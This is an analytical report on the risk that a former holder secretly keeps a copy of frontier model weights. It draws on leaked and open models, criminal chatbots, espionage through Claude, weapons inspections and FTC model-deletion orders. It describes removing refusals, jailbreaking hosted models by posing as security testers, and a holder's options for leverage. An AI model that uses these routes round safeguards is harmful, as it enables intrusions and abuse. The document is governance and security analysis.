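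Using more computing power to answer questions didn't help much either. When Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and took its most common answer, the scores didn't improve. This was only one simple method, but the result suggests that someone holding an old copy can't use extra computing power to make up for its weaknesses as easily in biology as in hacking.

The result is moderately reassuring about further training, at least for a model of that age. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so there may have been little left to gain. A model that starts closer to a threshold, as Mythos 5 does, would need a smaller gain to cross it. OpenAI also hoped to release the model it was testing, although it did bring in SecureBio.

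Tests of 2026 models have mostly examined the effect of removing refusals. Anthropic ran its expert exercises on a version of Mythos 5 with its harmlessness safeguards removed, and OpenAI did the same with Astra for several of its tests. Astra's scores hardly changed. On the protein test, the version without refusals scored 0.35, slightly below the standard model's 0.40, so removing refusals revealed little extra ability there. But a determined holder could also train the model to be good at biology, which the tests have mostly not covered.

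The custodian holds the same weights as the missing copy, so it can repeat OpenAI's experiment on them and find out roughly what the copy could become. It would still have to guess at the holder's data, budget and patience.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If safeguards added at the end of training are so fragile, a developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. A holder of the weights couldn't then recover that knowledge just by removing refusals. They would have to train the model on it, or at least find the right documents and give them to the model to read.

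The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and other recent work showed that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology and make that reduction harder to reverse. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

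Filtering had less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but hadn't had its biology data cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. But halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, since a model may learn the same facts from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and that its success may depend on how developers carry it out.

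Removing a whole field would make the model less useful for developing vaccines, which are among the few things that reduce the danger from existing copies. The removal might also do little to prevent the kind of help that worried Anthropic most, because Mythos 5 was good at combining published knowledge across fields, much of it harmless on its own.

For a withheld copy, the timing of data filtering matters most, because filtering helps only if the developer did it before training the model that was copied. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Even if a custodian found a way to remove it from its own weights, the copy wouldn't change. Filtering the next model's training data wouldn't affect the copy either. A developer that already meant to keep a secret copy would have little reason to filter, but one that filtered honestly would limit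 what a rogue employee could take years later.

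## Observed misuse of leaked and downloadable models

Models that have already left their makers' control give some idea of what people actually do with them and how long they keep using old ones, whereas tests can only estimate what somebody might do. Meta lost control of one model through a leak in 2023, and many developers have published weights deliberately. In both cases the maker can't take the weights back, so these models are the closest observable substitute for a withheld copy.

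### The LLaMA leak

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies quickly spread. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, but people were sharing the file over BitTorrent, which has no central copy to delete because users download pieces from one another.

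OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, but only as a service running on its own computers. In July Meta released Llama 2, an improved model that almost anyone could download legally. For at most four and a half months, therefore, the leaked model was the best one a person could run privately.

*Runaway LLaMA*, an article written at the time, predicted that bad actors would use the leaked model, but also said that open models had so far done much more good than harm. Stanford researchers made one early descendant, Alpaca, by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. As far as is publicly known, investigators have never traced a major crime to the leaked weights.

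This is only mildly reassuring. LLaMA was already behind the best closed models when it leaked, and without further training it mostly continued its input text. A laboratory hiding a copy would choose a much better model. The leak is more informative about secrecy, because Meta had shared the weights with a limited group and lost control of them within a week. A former holder would presumably trust far fewer people, but any one of them could leak the weights.

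### WormGPT and the services that followed

Since 2023, criminals have sold access to chatbots without safeguards. The first to become well known, WormGPT, went on sale on a hacking forum that June for roughly €60 to €100 a month. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) traces it to GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. WormGPT closed on 8 August, the day a journalist identified one of its creators.

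GPT-J was thus good enough to sell when it was two years old, even though the stronger LLaMA had been circulating for three months. The creator had reportedly begun work in February, just before LLaMA leaked, and didn't switch. Publicity ended the service after about two months, so it is unknown how long customers would have kept paying for GPT-J.

Other sellers reused the name with newer models. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two of these services. One, advertised in October 2024, appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model that Mistral had released ten months earlier. The other, advertised in February 2025, sent its customers' requests to xAI's hosted model Grok, with instructions meant to bypass Grok's safeguards. The evidence is imperfect because Simonovich identified the models largely by manipulating the chatbots into outputting their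 instructions, but the first chatbot's output also included technical details that match Mixtral.

Most of the criminal market now seems to depend on hosted models. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, published by the security company Trend Micro in January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported finding no criminal group running a model it had built itself. They examined Xanthorox, which is sold for $300 a month as an uncensored model on private hardware. Their analysis suggests that it secretly forwards requests to a mainstream model, probably Google's Gemini. Google also concluded in February that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial services. Ciancaglini and Sancho note that anyone can download uncensored models and run them at home, but they judged none of these as powerful as a fine-tuned Gemini. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a more mixed market, with some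 services using fine-tuned open-weight models.

Customers of WormGPT and similar tools probably get little for their money. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They sorted the threads by topic with software and examined about 3,200 by hand. Forum users often asked for free access to these tools, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded in using them to learn hacking or write working programs. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. Skilled users mostly turned to mainstream coding assistants, and used them for ordinary programming.

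People who succeed may not boast about it on a forum, and the sample ends before the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The nonprofit SaferAI has since tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model released in June. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with potential for misuse. So a criminal who wants a private model that won't refuse requests can now get a far better one than the forum users had.

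### Image models that run offline

The longest-running misuse of downloadable models involves images. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and other developers have released image models since. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) still describes open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice".

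IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025. That December, they also found 202 custom models, made by further training existing ones, on a single forum. Hughes and colleagues cite research from Anglia Ruskin University that also found abuse communities retraining models, partly to remove restrictions. The custom files are small, work offline and are easy to share, so removing them from one website doesn't stop people from using them.

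This misuse has continued for about three years, but nobody can say with much confidence how long offenders kept using any particular model, because the IWF's totals count images and videos, and offenders can remove the information that sometimes identifies which model made a file. Offenders have clearly taken up newer tools as well. The IWF recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

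Offenders on these forums advise one another against hosted models because they worry that the company running the model could record their activity and link it to them. Some forums ban people who use hosted models. The IWF estimates that the open models they use instead are several months behind the commercial ones, so they accept a weaker tool in return for privacy. An older generator is also no less harmful to the children whose likenesses it can produce when a newer one exists elsewhere. This case resembles a withheld copy more closely than WormGPT does, because the holder of a hidden copy also has a strong reason to avoid being watched, and some of the harm the copy could do doesn't depend on its being the best model.

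### Serious attacks through a monitored service

In the best-documented hacking operations, however, attackers used a hosted model that its developer was monitoring. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September of that year and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work without human help, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology, finance and chemical companies. The attackers got into only a few of them.

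Hughes and colleagues doubt that this changed much. They point out that Claude was coordinating widely available open-source hacking tools rather than inventing anything, and cite a rebuttal suggesting a high failure rate. Still, a state-sponsored group thought a monitored American service was worth using for espionage.

Others have done the same since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that was detected. A Chinese-speaking group had Claude search network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, and one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist attacked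 political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service.

Monitoring didn't prevent these operations, but it let Anthropic interrupt them by closing accounts. Defenders also have some control over malware that requests code from a hosted model while it runs, because the provider can cancel the malware's API key. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe one such program, MalTerminal, which researchers discovered in September 2025. It was written for an OpenAI interface that the company had started phasing out in November 2023. A provider could not use any of these measures against someone running a withheld copy of a model.

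### Capability, convenience and what providers can see

These attackers may have chosen hosted models because they were better. The best open-weight models were some months behind, which matters most in long attacks. Attackers want strong models. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed.

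Attackers accomplished a great deal in the hacking operations described in Anthropic's 2026 report, although none of the operations used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. A withheld copy could therefore be useful in a real operation long after better models had appeared.

Convenience matters too, especially for criminals. When they use a stolen API key, the legitimate customer pays for the computing and appears in the provider's records. Demand for stolen keys is strong enough to support resellers. Researchers at the security company Sophos saw brokers offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in posts that quickly attracted interest. Cost explains less about the espionage campaigns, because a state can easily afford its own server. The campaigns' operators may have wanted Claude's ready-made tools for running long tasks, or may not have expected Anthropic to notice.

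The third explanation is that misuse of hosted models is the kind that providers can see. Anthropic based one of its larger studies on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Every case in that sample used Claude, because Anthropic cannot observe the use of other companies' models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on wider sources, combining misuse of Gemini with the company's own research and break-in investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant. Even so, an investigator in a victim's network sees what the attacker did there, but usually cannot tell which model, if any, the attacker used to plan it.

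Differences in detection rates could badly distort the published record. Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers carry out 100 intrusions with hosted models and 100 with models on their own hardware. If providers catch 20% of the first group and investigators recognise the use of a private model in 1% of the second, the record would contain 20 hosted cases and one private case. Hosted models would appear to account for about 95% of the misuse when they accounted for half.

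Ordinary criminals probably do prefer hosted models. Hughes and colleagues found this preference in forum discussions, and Ciancaglini and Sancho found it by analysing criminal services, so neither result depends on a provider's monitoring. But Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded states and serious organised crime, and Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against assuming that spies and everyday criminals have the same needs. There is very little independent evidence on which models states run in their own facilities.

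One partial exception is LameHug, malware that appeared in Ukraine in July 2025. It sent requests to a model on the public platform Hugging Face for code to search infected computers. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group possibly connected to the Russian army. Investigators could tell that it used AI because the requests were written into the malware. The holder of a withheld copy could run the model on their own computers and release only the finished malware, which would look much like any other.

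### What incident counts measure

Counts of incidents also depend heavily on publicity and on where people look. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) is an entry in an incident monitor that the organisation compiles from news coverage. The entry is dated 17 June 2025, the same day as Simonovich's article, when one of the two services had been on sale for almost eight months and the other for almost four. If Simonovich had not investigated them, the monitor might have no entry for either.

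The IWF warns that its video total depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports, and that much of the activity takes place on private devices and encrypted networks it can't see. Its video count rose more than 260-fold in 2025, while IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing realistic AI material, up from 193. Both figures can be right because a single report may contain many files.

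Some apparent incidents aren't crimes. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used a downloaded AI model to write its own code. Two days later, researchers at New York University published a paper about the program, which they had built as an experiment. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies also have a commercial reason to present a small trial as a major threat. These companies rarely release their data. Public records can therefore overstate visible misuse while missing most hidden misuse.

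### A secret copy has few users and few helpers

A popular open-weight model has thousands of users, and some will be careless enough to get caught. Volunteers also help other users by publishing versions that don't refuse requests, writing programs that run large models on cheap hardware, and swapping custom models. People hiding a copy would have to do all this themselves. A rogue employee might manage little of it, but a state could assign a team of engineers and would have intelligence officers who already knew which networks they wanted to enter.

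Misuse by such a small group could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a state uses its copy in ten intrusions a year, and outsiders have a 2% chance of tracing each one to a hidden model. The chance that they trace none of the 50 intrusions in five years is about 36% (0.98^50). If thousands of people together misused a public model 1,000 times a year, the same 2% chance would produce about 20 known cases a year. The public model would look far more dangerous, although the state might have chosen much more valuable targets. A custodian who had seen no incidents in those five years would have only weak evidence that no copy existed.

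As the copy aged, its holder would face a choice like the one in the cases above, between an old private model and a newer hosted one. Sellers of criminal chatbots mostly moved to hosted models, while the abuse forums stayed with private ones. A careful holder could use both, with an ordinary account on the latest hosted model for innocent-looking work such as general programming, and the old copy for the parts of an operation that a provider might notice. The copy would then only have to be good enough for those parts, so it could remain useful even after newer models had overtaken it overall.

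## Case records of incomplete surrenders: weapons and deleted models

If misuse is unlikely to reveal a withheld copy, the custodian has to decide whether to believe the old holder's declaration. Arms inspectors have faced this problem when governments agreed to give up chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and might have kept some. American regulators have also ordered companies to delete AI models, but have mostly taken the companies' word that they did.

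### Syria's declared weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives death toll estimates from 1,144 to 1,466. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and agreed to declare and destroy its whole programme. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, arrived in October.

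Inspectors checked Syria's declared chemical stock carefully, despite the civil war. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) describes how they compared the first inventories with reports on each movement, loading and unloading papers from the ports, and records of the destruction. They tested a random selection of the chemicals before the ships left, and laboratories analysed samples later. Where fighting kept inspectors away from a site, tamper-proof cameras with satellite positioning recorded its condition. Trapp concluded that these checks gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted material along the way. According to The Jordan Times, 1,300 tonnes left the country.

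The checks on Syria's chemical weapons started from Syria's own declaration. On 23 June 2014, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014) announced that Syria had destroyed or shipped out all of its declared chemical weapons materials. Three weeks later, Syria added a factory for the poison ricin to its declaration.

A separate OPCW team had begun to examine the declaration in April 2014. Trapp writes that this work should ideally have started at once, but that removing the known chemicals took priority. The team interviewed leading members of the programme, visited sites and took samples. Syria had declared four chemical warfare agents and later added a fifth. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Arab affairs, reports that after almost three years samples had shown four more agents whose presence the government had not adequately explained.

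Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). Only seven of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised since 2014 were resolved. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but couldn't say how much was missing or where it was.

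### Later attacks, and the search after Assad

OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin against the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, so the government must either have kept some of its stock or made more after the surrender (Al-Bab, 2025). In January 2026 the investigators also attributed a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita to the air force. A helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system there, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The cylinder is weaker evidence of a hidden stock than the sarin, because cylinder attacks typically used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical.

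In 2020 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used in March 2017. Syria did none of this. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but neither the deadline nor the suspension led inspectors to the weapons.

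Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, on top of the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them, more than 12 years after the original declaration. In June, according to Arab News, Syria amended its declaration to include a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, two storage sites and empty munitions.

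The American diplomat quoted in News' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026) said the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction were empty, so they were much less dangerous than filled ones. Inspectors also dug up deteriorated barrels containing chemical warfare agents, one of which had partly broken down. Still, a government that kept casings, a production site and a nerve-agent ingredient had much of what it needed to start again.

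Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes the findings. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's ambassador accusing the OPCW of politicising its work. The new government has a reason to expose its predecessor, but the OPCW had raised doubts a decade earlier. Former experts from the programme also told the OPCW that the declaration had been incomplete, and in August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

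Even with a cooperative government, some evidence disappeared. In January 2026 inspectors visited a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. According to a statement to the Security Council, transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), the cylinders had been removed and reportedly destroyed at a scrap yard. Israel had also bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The bombing may have destroyed some weapons, but it makes it harder to establish what was there.

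The search continues. In November the OPCW's director-general said her team had found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, and a Syrian minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)).

### South Africa's uranium

By the end of the 1980s South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but he didn't tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. By then his government had also destroyed most of the designs and other weapons documents.

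The IAEA therefore had no bombs to count. It had the uranium that South Africa declared, and the operating records of the plant that had enriched it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs, and leaves a large amount of depleted uranium behind. Inspectors could check the plant with a simple balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 left in the waste + losses

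If South Africa had hidden some of its highly enriched uranium, the declared amounts would have added up to less than the plant had produced. Inspectors went through years of operating records, calculated how much the plant could have made, and compared the result with the declaration. In 1992 the IAEA reported an apparent discrepancy. After more measurements and discussions with the plant's staff, it found no sign that anything was missing, and in September 1993 it told its members that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

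The balance can never be exact. In an invented example, with figures of a realistic order of magnitude for a small weapons programme, a plant leaves 150 tonnes of depleted uranium. If inspectors' estimate of its average uranium-235 content is wrong by just 0.02 percentage points, their account is off by 30 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. An account can therefore look sound and still miss about one bomb's worth of uranium-235, and the IAEA acknowledged that verifying a first inventory after a long nuclear programme is inherently difficult.

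Most governments accepted the result anyway. South Africa had given up its bombs voluntarily, let inspectors visit places it hadn't declared, and made the programme's former staff available for interviews. Even so, only in about 2010 did the IAEA draw its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

### Iraq's undocumented destruction

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to destroy them under supervision. Iraq declared only part of what it had and denied having a biological weapons programme. That summer, it made the mistake of secretly destroying much of the undeclared stock, and it kept few usable records.

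Iraq admitted to some of this secret destruction in 1992, when inspectors were already finding contradictions. In 1995 it admitted making biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected that year, it also admitted putting them into weapons. The government led inspectors to a chicken farm where it said Kamel had hidden more than half a million pages of documents. By then inspectors had good reason to doubt even Iraq's true statements.

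Inspectors in Iraq could account for missiles and bombs much more fully than for liquid agents. They accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, partly by recovering remains of those that Iraq had destroyed. In early 2003 Iraq dug up fragments of biological bombs at Al-Aziziyah, and inspectors could account for 128 of the 157 that it said it had destroyed there. Iraq also said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and poured it away, and it proposed measuring the traces in the soil. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, replied that the results would be open to interpretation even if the measurement succeeded.

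In March 2003, UN inspectors wrote that about 10,000 litres of Iraq's anthrax had probably survived. The United States and its allies invaded that month. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpile and concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of it in 1991. Some Iraqi scientists explained that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to say so. Some of the ambiguity was also deliberate, because Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons.

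The inspectors had inferred from a gap in the records that there was probably a stockpile. This was reasonable, given that the government had lied for years, but it was wrong. A laboratory could end up in the same position if a nervous manager wiped a rack of backup drives the week before a handover and kept no list. The custodian would later find that the drives had existed, and the laboratory could not show what had happened to the weights on them.

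Some Iraqis did keep things back, on a much smaller scale. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the uranium centrifuge programme, dug up a barrel of designs and key parts that he had buried in his garden in 1991 on government orders. Another scientist had kept a vial of botulinum bacteria in his home refrigerator since 1993, although experts doubted that the strain would have made a good weapon. UN inspectors had found neither in years of inspections. Both were small, easy to store and meant to help restart a larger programme, so they resemble a drive of weights more than a missile does.

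### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and enforces some privacy rules, has ordered several companies to delete models they built from improperly obtained data. These orders are the closest legal precedent for surrendering a model, although the FTC issued them to stop companies from profiting from the data, not because it feared the models were weapons.

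The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. The 2021 final order required the company to delete the photos, the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with Ever users' facial data. The company had 90 days to delete the models and then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

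An order followed in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental permission. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built from it, again with a sworn statement. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security purposes for five years, because its searches for suspected shoplifters had wrongly flagged thousands of customers. The FTC also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images and any models derived from them, to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them, and to ask those companies for written confirmation.

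Similar orders required Amazon's camera company Ring to delete models derived from videos its staff had viewed improperly (2023), and the security company Avast to delete algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from customers' browsing histories (2024).

None of these orders required an independent inspector to confirm that the models were gone. The companies had to keep records and file compliance reports. The FTC could ask follow-up questions, and the companies risked large fines if they broke the orders. Rite Aid also needed regular outside assessments of its data security, but these did not involve searching for leftover models.

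That may be enough for a company that has little use for the old model and a lot to lose by lying. Everalbum had by then become Paravision, a face recognition business, and said it had already launched a new model trained without Ever users' data. Deleting a model does a company much less harm once it has a replacement. The holder of a frontier model under a halt would have no lawful replacement, so it would have far more reason to keep the old one.

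In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It demanded that everyone involved certify that they had destroyed the data, and it received all the certificates. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed, with the help of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who had signed one of the certificates. The public found out because an insider talked, and Facebook had apparently not checked whether the data was gone.

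Each order covers models made "in whole or in part" from the tainted data, so a company can't comply by deleting the original and keeping a retrained version. A handover agreement needs similar wording for fine-tuned and compressed versions, and perhaps for models trained on the original's outputs. Otherwise, an old holder could keep a slightly altered model and claim to have handed over every copy of the original.

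### Weapons and weights compared

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Chemicals need a factory; bacteria can regrow from a small sample | Each bomb needs tens of kilograms of enriched uranium | Anyone with access can copy the file, often within hours |
| Physical traces | Residues in soil and equipment; metal casings | Uranium particles; depleted uranium | An ordinary drive |
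| Records of production | Orders for ingredients, factory papers, filling records | Operating records that inspectors can check against uranium | Training, storage and access logs |
| Loss of potency | From weeks to decades, depending on the agent and its purity | Almost none for the uranium; other parts need upkeep | None, though other models may overtake it |
| Needed for use | Munitions, a means of delivery and trained crews | A working bomb and a means of delivery | A server and some engineers |

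The biggest difference between weapons and model weights is how easily weights can be copied. Syria had 42 fewer bombs after inspectors watched it destroy 42, but a laboratory that wipes 42 drives in front of a custodian may still have the same model on a forty-third, which would be as useful to it as all 43. Finding a hidden copy years later wouldn't show that it was the last one, because the holder could have copied it again the day before. Among the weapons, the Iraqi scientist's vial is the closest to a hidden copy, since a few living bacteria can replace a whole destroyed stock, but growing them takes equipment, time and skill.

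A uranium balance like South Africa's couldn't detect a copied model, because copying a file removes nothing from the original. A similar account of computation could reveal an undeclared model, though. Suppose a laboratory's chips could have done 100 units of computation in the two years before the handover, and its declared training runs, experiments and customer service account for 75. The other 25 might be idle time, failed runs or a model that the laboratory didn't declare. Inspectors could ask about the missing 25, as the IAEA asked about uranium. But the account would still balance if the laboratory declared every model and kept an extra copy of one.

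The Syrian inspectors got their strongest early evidence from physical traces of chemicals in places where the declaration could not account for them. Weights leave traces too, such as a log entry for a large transfer, a missing backup drive or an unexplained storage purchase. These are easier to erase than chemical contamination, and the people hiding a copy may also manage the logs. A custodian would be better off if independent parties held copies of the logs before anyone expected a handover.

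Records were valuable in every weapons case. South Africa's were credible because inspectors could compare them with uranium that still existed, while Iraq lacked records when it most needed them. This suggests that the old holder of model weights should delete nothing until the custodian has listed every known copy and can watch the deletion. That rule would protect an honest laboratory from being left without records, as Iraq was. It would do little to stop a dishonest laboratory that had already made an unlisted copy, which is why later proposals for checking AI declarations also rely on other evidence.

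Chemical weapons also lose some of their danger in storage. Iraq's impure sarin could decay within weeks or months. However, *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that chemical shells from before 1991, some holding mustard agent, had injured American soldiers who found them years after the 2003 invasion. A withheld file doesn't decay, so a copy found after a search as long as Syria's would be harmless only if other models and better defences had overtaken it by then.

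Using a chemical weapon takes more people and equipment than using a model. Syria needed production staff, filling equipment, aircraft and pilots, and its attacks left victims, craters and fragments for investigators to examine. An intrusion planned with a withheld copy may leave no evidence as distinctive, so tracing it to a hidden model would be much harder than tracing the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian air force.

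The lesson that carries over best is that insiders can expose what a holder conceals. In Iraq a defection led to the largest release of documents, and in Syria former experts helped the OPCW confirm what it had suspected. Wylie exposed the false certificates given to Facebook. But fear kept some Iraqi scientists quiet even when the truth would have helped their government, and most of the Syrian experts seem to have talked only once Assad was gone. A custodian that wants insiders to come forward sooner would have to protect them from the old holder while that holder is still powerful. It would also have fewer insiders to approach, because two or three engineers could hide a copy of the weights, while Syria's programme needed a large workforce.

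## Bargaining theory: whether a hidden copy gives leverage

The holder of a withheld copy has so far wanted to keep it secret, but to seek concessions, the holder has to tell the custodian about it and so admit to breaking the agreement. The custodian can then search for the copy, punish the holder and strengthen its defences, so disclosure may hurt the holder more than it helps.

### Why a secret can't coerce anyone

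*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate why a secret weapon deters nobody. In the film, the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet ambassador reveals it, an American general takes it for a trick. Real governments that reveal a secret capability also have to worry that an opponent who believes them will develop a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who changed their submarine programme, and the Americans needed years to regain some of their ability to track the submarines.

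*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains how hidden strength can lead to a fight that neither side wants. Because fighting is costly, some settlement usually leaves both sides better off. In the paper's example, two states want to divide $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If their chances of winning are even, each can expect $30 from fighting, so both gain from any split that gives each side more than $30. But one side may know something about its chances that the other doesn't. If a custodian puts its chance of winning at 70%, and a former holder that knows about its own hidden copy puts its chance at 75%, they expect $50 and $55 from the same fight. These add up to more than $100, so no split can satisfy both.

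Russia and Japan were in a similar position before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about Russia's forces than Russia knew about Japan's, but Fearon points out that Japan couldn't have corrected the Russians' mistake. They would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply said it was stronger than they thought, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

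In Fearon's basic model, an announcement with no direct effect on payoffs doesn't change what the other side demands. A custodian that offered better terms to anyone who claimed to have a copy would soon hear that claim from every former holder. A signal is convincing only if a bluffer couldn't or wouldn't send it.

The holder of a hidden copy of model weights could prove fairly easily that it has a working copy. The custodian has the same weights, so it could send the holder a new question and check the probabilities that the holder's copy assigns to each possible next word against its own. The holder's probabilities would be very hard to fake without the file. The exchange would not reveal where the copy is, but it would tell the custodian exactly which model it had to defend against.

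According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and the opponent may struggle to counter it. The copy meets both conditions, since the holder can duplicate the file and no software update can disable it. An exploit usually meets neither, because it may be hard to replace and one update can make it worthless. A holder who followed this reasoning would admit to having the model but keep its exploits secret.

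Long's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) adds that revealing a capability during a crisis achieves little unless the state can lock in what it gains. Otherwise the opponent can back down, fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. A custodian could likewise make concessions to the holder, repair its systems and then withdraw the concessions.

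### Four threats

The holder could threaten to use the copy, to publish it, to resume development from it, or to leave the arrangement altogether.

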